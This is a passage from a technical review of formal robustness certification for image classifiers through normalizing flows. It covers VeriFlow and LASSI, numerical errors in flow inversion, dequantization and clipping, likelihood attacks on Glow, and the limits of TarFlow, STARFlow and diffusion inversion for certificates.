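| 2024 | The same for a larger part of the region, with a one-layer classifier | Marabou 2 and ERAN | ERAN proved it in 20 milliseconds, Marabou reached its 200-second limit |
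| 2026 | Global robustness at ε = 0.001 | Marabou 2 | Proved in 3.7 seconds |
| 2026 | Global robustness at ε = 0.1 | Marabou 2 | False |

In the first experiment, Marabou also searched for counterexamples among all possible 10 by 10 pictures, and it returned meaningless noise. An engineer can learn more about how the classifier might fail in use from the counterexamples in the density region.

ERAN, which uses zonotopes, proved its properties much faster but cannot return a counterexample. It also cannot start from the full density region, because a region bounded by ℓ1 length is not a zonotope in three or more dimensions. The researchers therefore verified only part of the region.

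The 2026 robustness test did not cover its full region either. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that the verifier behaved erratically when a specification contained several networks, so they replaced the region with a small box containing less than 1% of it. They compared the global proof with separate local proofs for points sampled from this box. The global proof took less time than about 170 local proofs with Marabou, or about 160 with α,β-CROWN. For finding failures at ε = 0.1, the global search became faster than repeated local runs after 23 runs with Marabou and 7 with α,β-CROWN.

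MNIST has about 1,000 test pictures of each digit, and the researchers suggest that a global proof over the whole region could become worthwhile after 20% of them. If "less than 1%" refers to probability, the box should contain at most about 10 of these pictures, far fewer than the 160 needed to make the proof worthwhile. The researchers also say their running-time estimates may be optimistic.

The distance in the successful proof, ε = 0.001, is also very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it is about a quarter of one 8-bit brightness level, so no other 8-bit picture lies that close to a real one.

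α,β-CROWN could not take the global question as input at the time of these tests, but software support has since improved. Ladner and colleagues report that VNN-LIB 2.0, a new version of the standard format for such questions, allows several networks and nonlinear operations in one specification. They also report that the tools in the 2026 competition could process most benchmarks written in it. This might make the small box unnecessary, although Marabou's timeout in 2024 suggests that large latent sets would still be difficult.

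### What VeriFlow loses as a model of pictures

The AAAI paper compares VeriFlow with MaCow, another flow with a constant determinant. VeriFlow fitted every dataset better. Its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was −2,389 on MNIST, against −1,251 for MaCow, and −4,500 against −4,216 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MaCow, because the researchers had to train it with a learning rate 100 times smaller to keep it stable.

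Since both flows avoid scaling, this comparison cannot show how much worse a flow does without it. Glow, which uses scaling, gives a rough reference point. If the published figures use natural logarithms and pixel values from 0 to 1, VeriFlow needs about 5.9 bits per value on CIFAR-10. Glow needs 3.35, and storing the values without any model takes 8. VeriFlow's model had only 10 coupling blocks and the researchers trained it on a laptop, so much of the gap may be due to size. *Image Generation Models* (2026) prints CIFAR-10 samples from NICE and Real NVP and notes that Real NVP's are better, but Real NVP differs from NICE in more than scaling.

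The ℓ1 distribution itself does not seem to worsen the fit on images. In the 2024 version, the negative log-likelihood on MNIST (lower is better) was −1,679 with a normal distribution, −1,880 with a Laplace distribution and −2,013 with the log-normal one. On three small two-dimensional datasets, however, the log-normal distribution did worse than the normal one.

A constant determinant also limits the shape of the density regions. Every region is a stretched and bent copy of a single connected set, but real data can have separate clusters, such as images of zeros and sevens. A VeriFlow region that covers both clusters must also include a continuous path of images between them.

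Abu Zaid and colleagues tested their digit flows by encoding real pictures and comparing the codes with the intended distribution. For zeros, the lengths of the codes matched well. The largest difference between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0375, which is not statistically significant. But the directions of the codes did not match, as only about half of the coordinates passed a test of whether positive and negative values were equally common. They conclude that the density regions contain the typical digits but probably also atypical pictures.

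A user can correct the radius without retraining the flow by choosing r so that the intended share of held-out real pictures has codes inside the region. A proof then covers at least those pictures, however poorly the flow models the rest.

### The query for one real picture

A local certificate replaces the density region with a neighbourhood of one code. For a real picture x with label c = N(x), the query has four steps:

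1. Encode the picture as z₀ = E(x).
2. Let Z be the box of codes whose coordinates each differ from those of z₀ by at most δ.
3. If desired, keep only the codes in Z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r, so that the proof ignores untypical pictures.
4. Join D and N into one network, and ask the verifier whether any code in Z gives another class a score at least as high as that of c.

If no such code exists, N returns c for every picture decoded from Z, including x. All the constraints are linear, and D and N are piecewise affine, so an exact verifier can determine whether such a code exists, given enough time. This question needs only one combined network, unlike the global robustness question.

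The third step can accidentally remove the real image. In the two-pixel example, the code (1, 2.5) has length 3.5. With δ = 0.25 and r = 3.6, the constraint removes the corner (1.25, 2.75) but keeps the real image. With r = 3.4, it removes the real image as well, and a proof would cover only some of its neighbours. Unusual images often have long codes, so the user should check that r is at least ‖z₀‖₁.

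A segment along an attribute direction, like those LASSI uses, would be easier to verify than a box. GenProve's exact tracing works for any piecewise affine decoder, so it could follow the segment through both D and N.

Abu Zaid and colleagues do not run the local query in either version of the paper. Their local robustness tests use pixel balls around pictures sampled from the flow, and the verifier does not analyse the flow itself. The closest experiment is the 2024 proof that part of a density region gets the label 0. It passes a latent set through the flow and the classifier, as the local query does, but the set is not centred on the code of a real picture. Centring it there would not change the network, so the same tools could probably produce a local certificate for a 10 by 10 digit if the box is small enough.

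The images in VeriFlow's verification tests are much smaller than typical photographs. The largest have 784 values, compared with 12,288 for the small face images in the LASSI experiments. The classifier also has to be small. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* also verifies a generator and a classifier together, and reports that its method cannot handle classifiers as large as ResNet and DenseNet.

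No paper published since January 2025 appears to contain a deterministic certificate for a pixel classifier over a flow neighbourhood of real photographs. Several come close in one respect:

- *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) verifies controllers over sets of latent codes, but its latent space has fewer dimensions than the pictures, so most camera images have no exact code.
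- *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models* (2025) uses existing verifiers to certify boxes of latent codes, but the generator produces plans instead of images for a classifier.
- *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) certifies image classifiers in a generator's latent space by randomized smoothing, so its guarantees are probabilistic.
- *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) certifies a classifier that runs on an encoder's output, and its proof relies on a limit on how fast the encoder's output can change, not on an inverse.

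## Where exact inversion breaks down in practice

LASSI's proof and the local query for VeriFlow both assume that a flow's encoder and decoder are exact inverses. The formulas are, but computers round intermediate results, and image files store only whole brightness levels. Several recent flows also add noise or a compressing autoencoder. Any of these can bring back a gap between a photograph and the pictures that a certificate covers.

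### How rounding errors grow

Neural networks commonly use single-precision numbers, which have about seven significant digits. The encoder's rounding errors are therefore tiny, but the decoder can magnify them. Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, describe this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function stretches the distance between two inputs. If encoding adds an error δ to the code and decoding adds a further error δ₂ to the picture, the reconstruction x̂ satisfies

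‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lip(D)·‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖.

With Lip(D) = 10⁶, a code error of 10⁻⁷ can become an image error of 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is enough to change one pixel by 25 brightness levels out of 255. Behrmann and colleagues call it an exploding inverse when there is no limit to how much the decoder can stretch distances.

Rounding can prevent exact inversion, for example in a coupling layer that multiplies the second of two pixels by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight such layers, two pictures whose second pixels differ by 1 have codes that differ by only 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers near the second value in these codes are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so both pictures can end up with the same stored code. The decoder multiplies by 10 eight times but cannot restore the lost digits. A layer that only adds 0.123456789 causes very little error.

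Behrmann and colleagues prove that this difference holds generally. A coupling layer that only shifts, using a shift network t, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(t) in both directions, for all inputs. A layer that also scales, like Glow's, has no such bound over all inputs.

Training offers some protection, but only near the training images. The log-likelihood includes a log-determinant, which is the sum of the logarithms of the encoder's singular values. A logarithm falls steeply near zero, so training strongly discourages the encoder from shrinking any direction too much.

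### Glow on familiar and unfamiliar pictures

Behrmann and colleagues tested this by encoding and then decoding images from several datasets with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They did the same with a Residual Flow, whose layers add a correction g(x) to their input, with the Lipschitz constant Lip(g) below 1. A failure in the table means that the reconstruction contained infinite values.

| Pictures | Glow failures | Glow's mean error otherwise | Residual Flow's mean error |
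|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Three kinds of random noise | 100% | – | 0.002 to 0.017 |

The Residual Flow never failed, but on CIFAR-10 its error was about 460 times Glow's, because its inverse has no formula and the decoder has to approximate it in repeated steps.

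House numbers were the only out-of-distribution images that Glow always recovered. Yüksel and colleagues used the same dataset to show that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 can generate useful variations of out-of-distribution images, so their result may not extend to other kinds of photographs.

Inversion can also fail on pictures very similar to those a flow was trained on. Behrmann and colleagues trained three flows on 64 by 64 CelebA faces with 32 brightness levels, then searched for small changes to a training photograph that would make its reconstruction as bad as possible. They limited each change to half a brightness level, so the flow's training procedure could have produced every altered picture. For both flows with scaling layers, the search found a picture that looked the same as the original but decoded to undefined values. The Residual Flow did not fail in this way, although the search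 was weaker against it because memory limits allowed only five decoding steps.

Decoding can also fail for codes that don't come from a photograph. Partway through training, a Glow-type model for faces produced undefined pixels in several pictures decoded from random codes. An auditor who decodes points along a segment should therefore check every result for undefined pixels.

### Remedies

Behrmann and colleagues compare several ways to make the inverse more stable:

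- **Shift-only layers.** Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the shift network also limits that of the layer and its inverse. On CIFAR-10, a flow with such layers needed 3.55 bits per value, against 3.51 with scaling.
- **A narrower range of scales.** Keeping every scale between 0.5 and 1 removed the visible errors on generated CIFAR-10 pictures, and the flow needed 3.50 bits. One of the two face models that failed under the search had this restriction, so it is not a guarantee.
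- **A training penalty.** The penalty measures how far the outputs move apart when the input changes slightly in a random direction, for both the encoder and the decoder. In a classifier made of scaling layers, it raised the smallest singular value from about 2 × 10⁻¹² to 0.1, and the reconstruction error fell from infinity to about 0.001. Accuracy did not suffer.
- **Residual Flows.** A layer's inverse has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/(1 − Lip(g)).

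Earlier work uses fixed-point numbers, with which adding a shift and later subtracting it is exact. A flow built entirely from coupling layers that only add shifts could therefore be exactly invertible on a computer. VeriFlow has such layers, but it also multiplies by matrices, which would still cause rounding errors.

Worst-case limits on how much an inverse can stretch distances are rarely small enough to use in a proof. The Residual Flow for faces allowed Lip(g) up to 0.98, so each layer's inverse could stretch distances by a factor of up to 50. Across all 48 layers, the limit is 50⁴⁸, or more than 10⁸¹. The true factor is probably far smaller, but a certificate needs a proved or measured figure.

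### Adding the residual to the certified set

A user can measure the error for one photograph without knowing Lip(D). For a certificate through the decoder, the steps are:

1. Encode x and store the result as z₀, which must lie in the latent neighbourhood Z.
2. Decode z₀ and measure the distance from x to the result.
3. Add an upper limit on the rounding error made in decoding z₀, and call the total ρ.
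4. Prove that N returns the same label for every picture within ρ of D(z), for every z in Z.

The certificate then covers x, because x lies within ρ of D(z₀). Step 3 is necessary because the proof concerns the exact function D, but the computer evaluated a rounded version of it. One way to get the limit is to decode z₀ with interval arithmetic, rounding lower endpoints down and upper endpoints up. Double precision helps because it reduces each relative rounding error to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is still only 10⁻¹⁰ when magnified a million times.

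The same repair helped little with VAEs because a typical ρ was about 2.8. Glow's error on CIFAR-10 is only 0.000063, so the extra ball should rarely prevent a proof. If a photograph decodes to infinite values, the problem shows up in step 2 and the photograph gets no certificate.

A certificate after the encoder covers x without this repair, but the neighbours of x need one. If the computer returns D(z′) + δ₂ instead of D(z′), encoding that picture gives a code within

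η = Lip(E)·‖δ₂‖ + ‖δ‖

of z′. The proof must therefore hold for every code within η of the segment. Measuring a few neighbours cannot establish η for all of them, so the user needs a proven limit on how much the encoder stretches distances in this region. LASSI would also have to add noise in every latent direction, not just along the attribute vector.

### Neighbours that have to be image files

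An 8-bit image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A flow models a continuous density, which could become infinitely high at those 256 values, making the likelihood meaningless. Dequantization prevents this by adding uniform noise, one brightness level wide, to every value during training.

The flow can recover a photograph despite dequantization. An auditor can encode the photograph without noise, or with every value at the middle of its interval, and the flow returns the same array apart from rounding errors. The auditor should record which array they encoded, because the photograph's code changes with the noise.

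The decoded neighbours are harder to handle because the decoder returns values such as 131.4 or 258.2, and saving them as an image requires rounding the first to 131 and clipping the second to 255. The saved image is then no longer D(z′), and its code is usually not z′.

The two-pixel coupling layer from the Glow section shows the effect. It encodes (x₁, x₂) as y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂·2^(x₁) + 3·x₁. The certified segment contains the codes whose first coordinate is between 0.5 and 1.5 and whose second is 7. The code (1.3, 7) decodes to about (1.3, 1.259). If files can store only one decimal place, the saved picture is (1.3, 1.3), which has the code (1.3, 7.10). The encoder has magnified a rounding error of 0.04 to 0.10, so the new code is not on the segment.

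In a real flow, the segment is a line in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the pictures that a file can store are isolated points. The decoded curve passes through the original photograph, but it would pass through another storable picture only by coincidence. Read strictly, a LASSI certificate covers infinitely many arrays of real numbers but probably only one storable picture, the original.

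Rounding may also move the code substantially. Glow needs 3.35 bits per value on CIFAR-10. If its codes are standard normal, each coordinate contributes about 2.05 bits, and dividing the range into 256 levels adds 8. The log-determinant must account for the difference, 10.05 − 3.35 = 6.7 bits per value, so the encoder stretches distances between images by an average factor of 2^6.7 ≈ 104 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Rounding typically changes a value by 0.29 levels, or about 0.0011, which would move each code coordinate by about 0.12 and the whole 3,072-number code by about 6.5. For comparison, LASSI's attribute vectors for faces are 8 to 16 units long. This is a rough estimate that treats the encoder as linear over such small changes. The classifier may well ignore the movement, but a proof for the segment does not establish that.

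Clipping can have a larger effect. If an edit brightens a highlight to 300, clipping lowers it to 255, a change of 45 levels. Clipping also can't be undone, because 260 and 300 both become 255.

Both problems have a straightforward solution for a certificate through the decoder. On a scale from 0 to 1, clipping a value v is the same as calculating

ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1),

so a verifier can treat it as one more piecewise affine layer. Rounding then changes each value by at most half a level. A proof that allows every pixel of every clipped picture to change by that much covers all the files that could result. Gowal and colleagues certified some classifiers for changes of up to 8 levels, so half a level is a modest addition, although it rules out exact tracing.

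The simplest solution for LASSI is to state that its certificate applies to unrounded arrays. A stronger claim would require a proof for all codes near the segment, including those that clipping produces.

### Unusual inputs

In exact arithmetic, Glow has a code for every image, even static, so an auditor needs another way to reject photographs that are too unusual for a meaningful certificate. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, showed that using the flow's likelihood for this can let unusual photographs through and reject ordinary ones.

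The attack searched for small changes that would make a picture as unlikely as possible under the model. The table gives the average score in bits per value, where a higher score means a less likely picture.

| Largest change, in brightness levels | Glow on CIFAR-10 | The same after hybrid training | Glow on bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
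| 4 | 320 | 5.3 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 5.9 | 27.0 |

Real NVP had the same weakness. With changes of up to 8 levels, its average score on CelebA rose from 2.9 to 24.9, while random changes of the same size raised it only to 5.8.

Pope and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it to raise its likelihood under the model. One resulting picture still looked like noise but scored 4.2 on the CIFAR-10 model. A filter that rejected scores above 5 would accept this noise but reject many real pictures in which no value had changed by more than one level.

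Their analysis of a simple linear flow helps explain this sensitivity. Such a flow fits a normal distribution to the data. For a picture at the centre of that distribution, the most damaging change is along the direction in which the data vary least. If pictures have a standard deviation of only 0.001 along some direction, the encoder stretches that direction by a factor of 1,000 to give the code a standard deviation of 1. A change of 0.03 along it then moves the code by 30 units and lowers the log-likelihood by 30²/2 = 450. Photographs plausibly have many such directions, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

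This also shrinks the pixel ball that a certified latent ball is guaranteed to cover. If the encoder stretches distances near a photograph by up to 1,000, a latent ball of radius 1 is guaranteed to cover only the images within a pixel distance of 0.001, which is much less than a change of one brightness level in a single pixel value.

Hybrid training, which uses equal numbers of ordinary and attacked pictures, made the scores far more stable, as the table shows. Pope and colleagues tested this with the same kind of search, so a different attack might still succeed.

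In later experiments, Behrmann and colleagues found that their Glow model could not reconstruct any of the random noise. This is a more basic problem because the likelihood formula assumes that the encoder is invertible. Behrmann and colleagues warn that methods using Glow's likelihood to detect unusual pictures may be unreliable.

The round trip through encoder and decoder tests only numerical accuracy, so a more stable flow does not make the neighbourhood around an input meaningful. The Residual Flow recovers an image of random noise with a small error, which means a certificate could cover that image. Adding the vector for pale skin to its code would produce another array, but the change would have no meaning because the image contains no skin.

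### TarFlow: an exact flow with a denoising step

The certification studies use flows that are old by the standards of image generation. TarFlow, which Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Apple introduced in *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models*, produces much better pictures. It divides a picture into patches and uses a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to calculate a shift and scale for each patch from the patches before it. The decoder recovers the patches in the same order, so it has the values it needs to undo each shift and scale. The code has as many values as the picture, and the inverse is exact. On 64 by 64 ImageNet pictures, TarFlow needed 2.99 bits per value, compared with 3.81 for Glow.

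When training for generation, Zhai and colleagues add more noise than dequantization requires. Its standard deviation is typically 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 6 brightness levels, compared with 0.002 for the usual uniform noise. With only the uniform noise, decoding random codes caused constant numerical problems and produced no sensible pictures. They suspect that the narrow noise makes the flow ill-conditioned, the weakness Behrmann and colleagues describe.

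A model trained on noisy pictures also generates noisy pictures. TarFlow therefore applies a final correction to the decoded picture y:

x̂ = y + σ²·∇ log p(y),

where σ is the standard deviation of the training noise and ∇ log p(y) points in the direction in which the log-likelihood rises fastest.

This correction brings back a reconstruction error. The code of a photograph x decodes to x without the correction, but to x + σ²·∇ log p(x) with it, which equals x only where the gradient is zero. If the data are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, the correction multiplies each value by s²/(s² + σ²). A detail that varies ten times as much as the noise then loses about 1% of its strength, while one that varies as much as the noise, such as faint skin texture, loses half.

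If an auditor leaves out the correction, the certified set contains the photograph, but its neighbours may look grainy. Including the correction makes the neighbours cleaner, but the photograph then needs a residual ball again, and the verifier has to analyse the gradient of the whole flow. For a certificate after the encoder, the identity E(D(z)) = z holds only for the uncorrected pictures, so the corrected pictures would not show exactly what the certificate covers.

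Shift-only layers like VeriFlow's are easier to verify and more stable, but restricting TarFlow to them made its generated images much worse. When Zhai and colleagues removed the scaling and kept only the shifts, the Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) rose from 5.7 to 51.0.

Work from 2026 still relies on noise. *The Coupling Within* (2026) credits TarFlow's input noise with greatly improving generalization. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (2026) trains TarFlow at many noise levels, generates a very noisy image, and then denoises it repeatedly. The final image is therefore further from the flow's exact output than it is with TarFlow's single correction.

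### STARFlow and learned inverses

*STARFlow* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar flow to the latent codes of a pretrained autoencoder instead of pixels. The autoencoder reduces a 256 by 256 colour picture, with 196,608 values, to a 32 by 32 grid with four channels, or 4,096 values. The flow is exactly invertible between these values and its own code, but the autoencoder recovers the picture only approximately, which the paper writes as x ≈ D(E(x)). Because the grid has 48 times fewer values than the picture, the autoencoder cannot recover every picture exactly.

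STARFlow also adds noise with standard deviation 0.3 to the autoencoder's codes, and Gu and colleagues retrain the pixel decoder to handle it. The retrained decoder replaces TarFlow's correction, but the result is still an approximation. They say that invertibility lets users encode pictures directly for editing. But only the compressed version of a picture can be inverted exactly, so a certificate has the same problems described for VAEs.

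Compression clearly helps generation. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, STARFlow's Fréchet Inception Distance was 2.40, against 5.56 for a TarFlow model that works on pixels. Gu and colleagues list their reliance on pretrained autoencoders as a limitation and leave open whether training the autoencoder and flow together would work better. Joint training could reduce the reconstruction error, but could not remove it for every picture as long as the code is shorter than the picture.

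*Bidirectional Normalizing Flow* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also gives up the exact inverse. Its system, BiFlow, keeps a TarFlow-type encoder but trains a separate network to approximate the encoder's inverse and remove the noise in a single pass. BiFlow also works on an autoencoder's codes, so a photograph passes through two approximate inverses. With networks of similar size, BiFlow achieved a better Fréchet Inception Distance than the exact inverse (2.39 against 6.83) and was up to 42 times faster, including the pixel decoder. Lu and colleagues suggest that the learned inverse does better partly because they train it to reconstruct real pictures directly. But a certificate requires a limit on the error for the particular photograph, even if the average error is low.

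STARFlow2, a successor that *Normalizing Flow Maps* (2026) cites, appeared in May 2026 and combines flows with language models. Before using it to certify photographs, one would need to check whether it uses a compressing autoencoder between the flow and the pixels.

### Diffusion inversion

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can also run without randomness. The picture then follows a path determined by a velocity v(x), and following the path backwards turns a photograph into a code. This inverse is exact in continuous time, but a computer has to take finite steps.

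Suppose one step replaces x with x + 0.1·v(x), where the velocity v(x) equals x. Starting from 1, the step gives 1.1. Undoing it exactly requires the velocity at 1, but the computer only has the point 1.1. Using the velocity at 1.1 gives 1.1 − 0.11 = 0.99 instead of 1. Smaller steps reduce this error but don't remove it.

Exact variants can avoid the error by keeping two copies of the picture and updating each with a quantity calculated from the other, as coupling layers do. Starting from two identical copies of a photograph, the method recovers both up to rounding error. However, the code is twice as long as the picture, so E(D(z)) = z cannot hold for every code. A neighbouring code generally decodes to two slightly different pictures, and re-encoding only one of them gives a different code. Such a method could support a certificate through the decoder, but it lacks the identity that LASSI's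 proof relies on.

Many diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, also work on an autoencoder's compressed codes. STARFlow can use the same autoencoder. Even if every diffusion step is exactly invertible, the user recovers the code exactly but the photograph only approximately.
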